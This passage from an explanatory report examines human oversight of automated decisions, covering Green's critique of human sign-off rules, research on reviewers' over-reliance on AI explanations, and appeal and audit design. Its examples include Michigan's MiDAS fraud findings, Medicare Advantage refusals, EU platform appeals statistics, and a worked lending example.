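Rationales also carry a risk that heatmaps do not, because reviewers can mistake good writing for good reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

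### Green's argument

A rule that requires a human reviewer may do harm if reviewers often fail to catch mistakes. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption the evidence contradicts. Such a policy leaves a flawed system's errors in place but gives officials a reason to adopt the system and the public a reason to accept it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the employee who signed off.

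Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before using it, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both the justification and the evidence.

The argument also applies to private lenders in Europe, where a loan officer's involvement can weaken an applicant's GDPR rights even if the officer corrects few of the model's mistakes. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection publication, examines, among other assumptions, the ideas that a decision is no longer automated once a human supervises the system and that explanations improve oversight.

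One reply is that reviewers can be useful without being reliable. In every condition of Goyal and colleagues' experiment, people working with the biased model treated men and women more equally than the model alone did, even though explanations reduced the benefit. Officer A in the table above misses a quarter of the model's mistakes but still raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 90. Officer B, however, lowers it to 68. Nobody can tell which kind of officer a lender has without testing them, so this reply supports Green's demand for evidence.

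Another reply is that some cases need human judgement. In a case study of lending, the research institute HIIG calls it indispensable in credit decisions, particularly ambiguous ones. Green's objection is strongest against routine sign-off, where the reviewer has the same information as the model and no particular reason to doubt it. An applicant who contests a refusal can point to a specific mistake and send documents, which gives the reviewer something to check. The experiments above did not test this kind of review, so they do not show that it fails.

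### What helps reviewers correct mistakes

A reviewer can record a decision before seeing the model's output and then give a reason for any change. This is one form of what *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) calls cognitive forcing, which is deliberate friction that makes people think before they agree. It does not prevent over-reliance by itself. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before they saw the model's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, those with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time. Recording the first answer at least lets the organisation see how often reviewers switch to a wrong suggestion.

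Someone who reviews only appeals knows that the model refused all of those applicants. The lender could mix in some applications that the model approved and hide the outcomes from the reviewer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform a model, and that their value depends on whether they let someone check the answer. For example, if a clerk has entered the wrong debt ratio, an attribution will look normal to the officer, who needs the bank statements to find the error. The radiologists could compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with the scan, which may be why written reasoning seemed to help them more than word highlights helped people judging biographies.

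Reviewers may also benefit from seeing evidence against the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm selected which of a language model's analyses people saw while they predicted incomes or reoffending. It more often selected supporting analyses when the recommendation was right and contradicting ones when it was wrong, and people's decisions became more accurate. This only works if the algorithm has some sign of which recommendations may be wrong. A lender could also use that information to choose which files to review.

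**Time.** Human overseers often have many cases to review and little time, according to a remark by Green that the Financial Times quoted and Hindi (2025) repeats in *Green*. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for making organisations accountable for their use of language models, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much work or the output is fluent. It recommends giving reviewers evidence, information about the model's uncertainty and clear criteria. These warnings are plausible, but the experiments above did not vary how much time reviewers had, so they cannot show how much having more time would help.

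**Facts the model lacked.** Goyal and colleagues' participants saw only five of the model's 14 original inputs, so they knew less about the applicants than the model did. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only information that the professionals also had, though the fair model got less of it. Reviewers in both experiments had no way to phone an applicant or ask for a document. The professionals thought their main strength was judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but the experiment gave them almost no chance to do this.

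## Running an appeal process and learning from its results

An appeal gives the reviewer something specific to check, but it helps only if applicants know they can appeal and the appeal reaches someone who can change the decision. The lender also has to review decisions about applicants who didn't appeal, because the same fault may have affected them.

### Designs for a right to contest

Laws that let people contest a decision differ in how much of the procedure they specify and in whether they define what counts as a mistake.

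| | Detailed procedure | Little procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation applies a legal test | US credit card billing disputes | EU right to have search results removed |
| No legal test for the organisation to apply | US copyright takedowns | GDPR right to contest automated decisions |

The GDPR gives people a right to contest an automated decision, but it provides neither a procedure for doing so nor a test for settling the dispute. Rules for other disputes provide at least one of these. The US Fair Credit Billing Act provides both. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles. The act lists the errors that count, such as charges for goods that never arrived, and lets the cardholder withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. US copyright law provides a procedure. If an uploader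 formally objects to the removal of a video, the platform must normally restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright holder sues, but the platform does not have to decide who is right. The EU's "right to be forgotten" requires search engines to weigh privacy against the public interest, but sets little procedure.

Fixed deadlines are easy to enforce, and people can see what they need to prove from a list of errors that are grounds for appeal. An open-ended right to appeal can cover complaints that nobody foresaw, but the organisation has to design its own process. A lender with thousands of refusals could publish deadlines and the usual grounds for appeal while still accepting other grounds.

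### The steps of an appeal

The process starts with a notice that explains the decision and how to challenge it. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, says repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. A loan applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and does not appear to have published a final version. Notices usually fail because they give the applicant nothing specific to dispute, or because they go to an address or online account the applicant no longer uses.

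The applicant then needs access to the file. A lender can send the recorded inputs with every refusal or only on request. Sending them every time costs little and lets applicants spot wrong figures immediately. The reviewer needs the same record, plus the version of the model that made the decision. The usual failure is that the organisation did not keep this material or cannot find it, so the draft guidance recommends an audit trail.

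The lender has to choose a deadline and a format for the applicant's submission. Multiple-choice answers are quick to process but leave no room for an unexpected explanation. Short deadlines can expire before people learn of the decision. An organisation demanding money also has to decide whether to collect it while the appeal is open.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's limits, access to all the data it used, and the authority to change the outcome. They should consider any new evidence and record how they reached their conclusion. The ICO distinguishes this human intervention, which a person requests after an automated decision, from human involvement in making the decision. Spot checks don't count as intervention because the affected person doesn't initiate them.

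Even a qualified reviewer can fail by repeating the original calculation. If an officer re-enters the refused applicant's recorded income, debt ratio, credit history and address into the loan formula, the score will again be −0.35. The officer has to check the figures against documents and ask whether the applicant's circumstances make the formula unsuitable.

Under the draft guidance, the organisation has one month to act on the request, or up to three if the request is complex. A useful reply addresses each of the applicant's points and states what the reviewer checked. A standard letter that only confirms the refusal gives the applicant no way to judge whether to challenge the decision further.

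If the appeal succeeds, the lender has to correct the decision and its consequences, such as a debt it reported to a credit agency. It should also search for similar cases. A typing error may affect one person, but software that attaches the wrong credit file could affect hundreds, and organisations often compensate only those who complained.

If the appeal fails, the applicant may be able to go to an ombudsman, a regulator, a court or a private dispute body. Some of these can issue binding decisions, while others can only make recommendations. An outside body can do little if the organisation withholds the file or ignores the result.

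### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Nearly all of these steps failed in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS in 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS followed fixed rules written by the agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported and sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match. They had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not reply, MiDAS classified their cases as intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same classification even if the person said the mistake was unintentional.

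Many mismatches occurred because the agency averaged wages over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed.

MiDAS then issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person, but neither explained why it thought the person had lied. A third document demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal if the person had a good reason. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the person did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their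 wages.

Many people did not know about any of this. An earlier opinion in the same case, vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, explains that MiDAS reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. Others were never sent. The lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2015 the agency demanded $34,475 from her, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Another plaintiff's notices went to an old address, and the state took nearly $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds.

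The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* cites testimony from an agency lawyer that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his superiors had not listened. The agency's director switched off the automated findings in August 2015 after staff reported that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A month later, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not determine fraud.

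Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first review of some of the cases found 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong. The full review gave lower figures, though people still quote 93 per cent for the whole system. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

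| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The review reversed 43,928 fraud findings, or 70 per cent, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). In most of them, the agency had overpaid the person but found no intention to deceive. Human involvement was not enough to prevent mistakes, which is unsurprising because staff could use the same rules as MiDAS. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, about a ninth of the number the review reversed.

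Michigan refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, but in 2019 it was still looking for about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Refunds could not undo all the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or continued to fail credit checks. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement after nearly nine years, which the court approved in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because their procedures had not violated any clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). Michigan has since banned fraud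 findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and it reverses 80 of those refusals. The reversal rate is 80 per cent, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent. The total is 80 wrong refusals if the 900 that nobody appealed were all correct, and 980 if they were all wrong.

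To narrow this range, the lender can review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If it reviews 200 and finds 20 wrong, it can estimate that 10 per cent of the 900, or 90, were wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives 170 wrong refusals out of 1,000, or 17 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 14 and 20 per cent.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers judge the sampled cases correctly, but they lack information that an applicant could provide in an appeal, such as a payslip or the fact that the debt ratio is wrong. The lender should therefore ask the people in the sample to check their data, or the estimate will probably be too low.

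In Michigan, the lack of an appeal was clearly no sign that a fraud finding was right, since 70 per cent of the unappealed findings were overturned on review. Administrative judges reversed or changed a smaller share, 41 per cent, of the agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers all kinds of decisions, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Refusals of medical treatment

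Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for people over 65. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

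Insurers therefore reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed, so even if all the appealed refusals that insurers upheld were correct, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent, almost the same range as in the loan example. KFF also notes that some requests may have lacked documents that arrived only with the appeal, in which case the refusal may have been reasonable when the insurer made it.

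Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures do not separate decisions made with AI from ones made by people, so they are not evidence about automated decisions in particular.

Kaiser's plans had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest success rate, 51.0 per cent. One might have expected the low appeal rate to go with a high success rate, because only people with the strongest cases would appeal. Centene's plans had the highest success rate, 95.5 per cent. Ranking insurers' accuracy by appeal success rates would be unsafe, because insurers differ in how they make the first decision, how they handle appeals and who their patients are.

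### Decisions by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act produces the largest public record of appeals. When a platform removes or restricts content, it must give the user a statement of reasons that cites a law or a term of service (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The user can appeal to the platform and also take the dispute to an independent body. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30 per cent of them (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

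The first two rows of the table below use figures from a blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the numbers in the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. The other rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers one of the independent bodies from April 2025 to March 2026.

| Type of appeal | Decisions | In favour of the user |
|---|---|---|
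| Complaints to platforms | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Disputes before independent bodies | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 10,285 | 88.4% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after reviewing the content | 2,907 | 59.0% |

The last two rows differ because in 72 per cent of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and found for the user by default. A user who wins by default has not had their case reviewed, and the decision is not binding. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. The centre could examine fewer than 150 suspensions, and it overturned 35 per cent of them. The 85.5 per cent in the second row probably includes many default decisions too, so it does not show that platforms get six out of seven disputed decisions wrong.

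A platform may change nothing after a user wins a dispute. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give figures from User Rights, the dispute body where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in about 90 per cent of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13 per cent.

The platforms also publish error rates for their automated systems. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 per cent, meaning that 2.4 per cent of the content its systems flagged did not break the rules. Yet it reversed its original decision in 46.2 per cent of the complaints it decided. Both figures can be right if users complain mainly about mistakes. But 46.2 per cent of 15.4 million complaints is about 7.1 million reversals, or 2.8 per cent of the 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative to enforce its terms. That is already higher than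 the reported error rate of 2.4 per cent, and it excludes mistakes that nobody complained about. Some complaints may concern older decisions or decisions made by people, so this does not prove that the precision figure is wrong, but a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to explain the discrepancy.

Nobody can reliably calculate what share of decisions users contest, because even the number of decisions is uncertain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports with the 630 million statements of reasons they had sent to a public database in the same half-year. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative but filed 169 million statements for them. YouTube reported 30 million such actions, leaving out advertisements, and filed 170,000 statements.

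### Who appeals and who does not

Some people do not know they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says platforms keep the independent bodies that handle disputes "Europe's best-kept secret". In the second half of 2025, users submitted only one dispute to these bodies for every 3,000 complaints platforms decided.

Others appeal but fail because the rules are hard to understand. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because the dispute was outside the law's scope. Platforms need some protection from abuse, but the risk of suspension may also deter people who are unsure of their case. YouTube reported deciding 7 million complaints and issuing 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints.

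Organised help increases the number of appeals. Appeals Centre Europe attributes its busiest month, March 2026, to strong participation by user groups. The number of appeals from a group may therefore depend on whether it has an active association as well as on how many mistakes affect it.

These records show how many people appealed but not why others didn't. A lender could find out by asking the people in its random sample whether they received the notice, understood it and considered appealing. If most never saw the notice, a simpler appeal form would not help them.

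### Using appeals to direct the audit

The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. For this to work, the reviewer has to record both the reason given on the original notice and the cause of the reversal. Suppose the lender does this for its 1,000 refusals.

| First reason on the notice | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Most common cause of reversal |
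|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 200 | 45 | 43 | Another person's credit file (31) |
| Debt ratio | 300 | 30 | 24 | Wrong figure recorded (15) |
| Income | 300 | 15 | 10 | New payslips (9) |
| District D | 200 | 10 | 3 | Out-of-date address (3) |

The 31 mixed-up credit files suggest a fault in how the lender matches files to applicants. The auditor should check the other 155 refusals that gave credit history as the first reason, even though nobody appealed them, and then any approvals based on files from the same source. Explanations help with this search because applicants affected by the same fault are likely to have similar attributions.

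The low number of reversals over the district does not show that using the district to score applicants is fair. The reviewers apply the lender's own rules, which deduct 0.40 points for living in D, so they can correct a wrong address but not the rule. If the notices did not mention the district, nobody would appeal over it.

Recording the cause of each reversal can expose a recurring error. Partway through its review of fraud findings that had some staff involvement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and it published the reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals. New information from the claimant accounted for another 15 per cent, and in 7.5 per cent the agency had received the relevant information after its decision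 but not acted on it. If the agency had recorded causes this way for its earliest appeals, it might have found the averaging problem within months.

The lender should also compare groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 refusals went to the ethnic group concentrated in district D, and the lender reviews 100 random unappealed refusals from each half.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 500 |
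| Appeals | 20 | 80 |
| Reversed on appeal | 16 | 64 |
| Wrong among 100 reviewed | 15 | 5 |
| Estimated wrong among all unappealed | 72 | 21 |
| Estimated wrong in total | 88 | 85 |

The model was wrong about equally often for the group and for everyone else, and the reversal rate was 80 per cent for both. But appeals corrected fewer than a fifth of the mistakes for the group, compared with about three-quarters for everyone else. After the appeals, about 72 people in the group still had a wrongful refusal, compared with 21 others. The appeal process created this disparity, and the lender could not have found it from the appeals alone.

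Appeals are biased in another way, because hardly anyone appeals an approval. A lender that adjusted its model only in response to successful appeals would keep making it more lenient and never learn from them about bad loans. Platforms get appeals against both removing content and leaving it up, since people who report harmful content can contest a decision not to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63 per cent of decisions to leave content up when it reviewed the content, and 52 per cent of removals.

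### Individual appeals and systemic audits

US proposals for regulating automated decisions have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments, while EU law combines such controls with individual rights. There is a strong case for relying on audits when the people affected have little time, money or knowledge. An audit can protect people who never received a notice, and it can measure a gap between groups, which no single applicant can see. Auditors can also question the rule itself, as with the deduction for district D.

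But an auditor who looks for patterns will rarely notice a single wrong debt ratio or a diagnosis like Yaojun's. The affected person often already knows such facts. An appeal also gives people a decision about their own case, whereas an auditor could conclude that a model is accurate enough and leave the remaining mistakes in place.

In Michigan, contesting decisions and auditing them worked together, though very slowly. Lawsuits on behalf of claimants, press coverage and a federal inquiry put pressure on the agency, and one of the lawsuits led to a settlement that required the agency to review its fraud findings. The review covered tens of thousands of people who had not appealed. With either alone, many wrong findings would probably have stood.

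A lender with limited staff therefore should not assign all of them to appeals. In the example with 1,000 refusals, deciding the 100 appeals corrects 80 mistakes, while reviewing 200 random cases corrects only 20, so appeals correct eight times as many per case. But the random review lets the lender estimate that about 70 mistakes remain in the other 700 files. If those mistakes have the same causes as the ones found in the appeals, the lender can search for them directly instead of reading every file.
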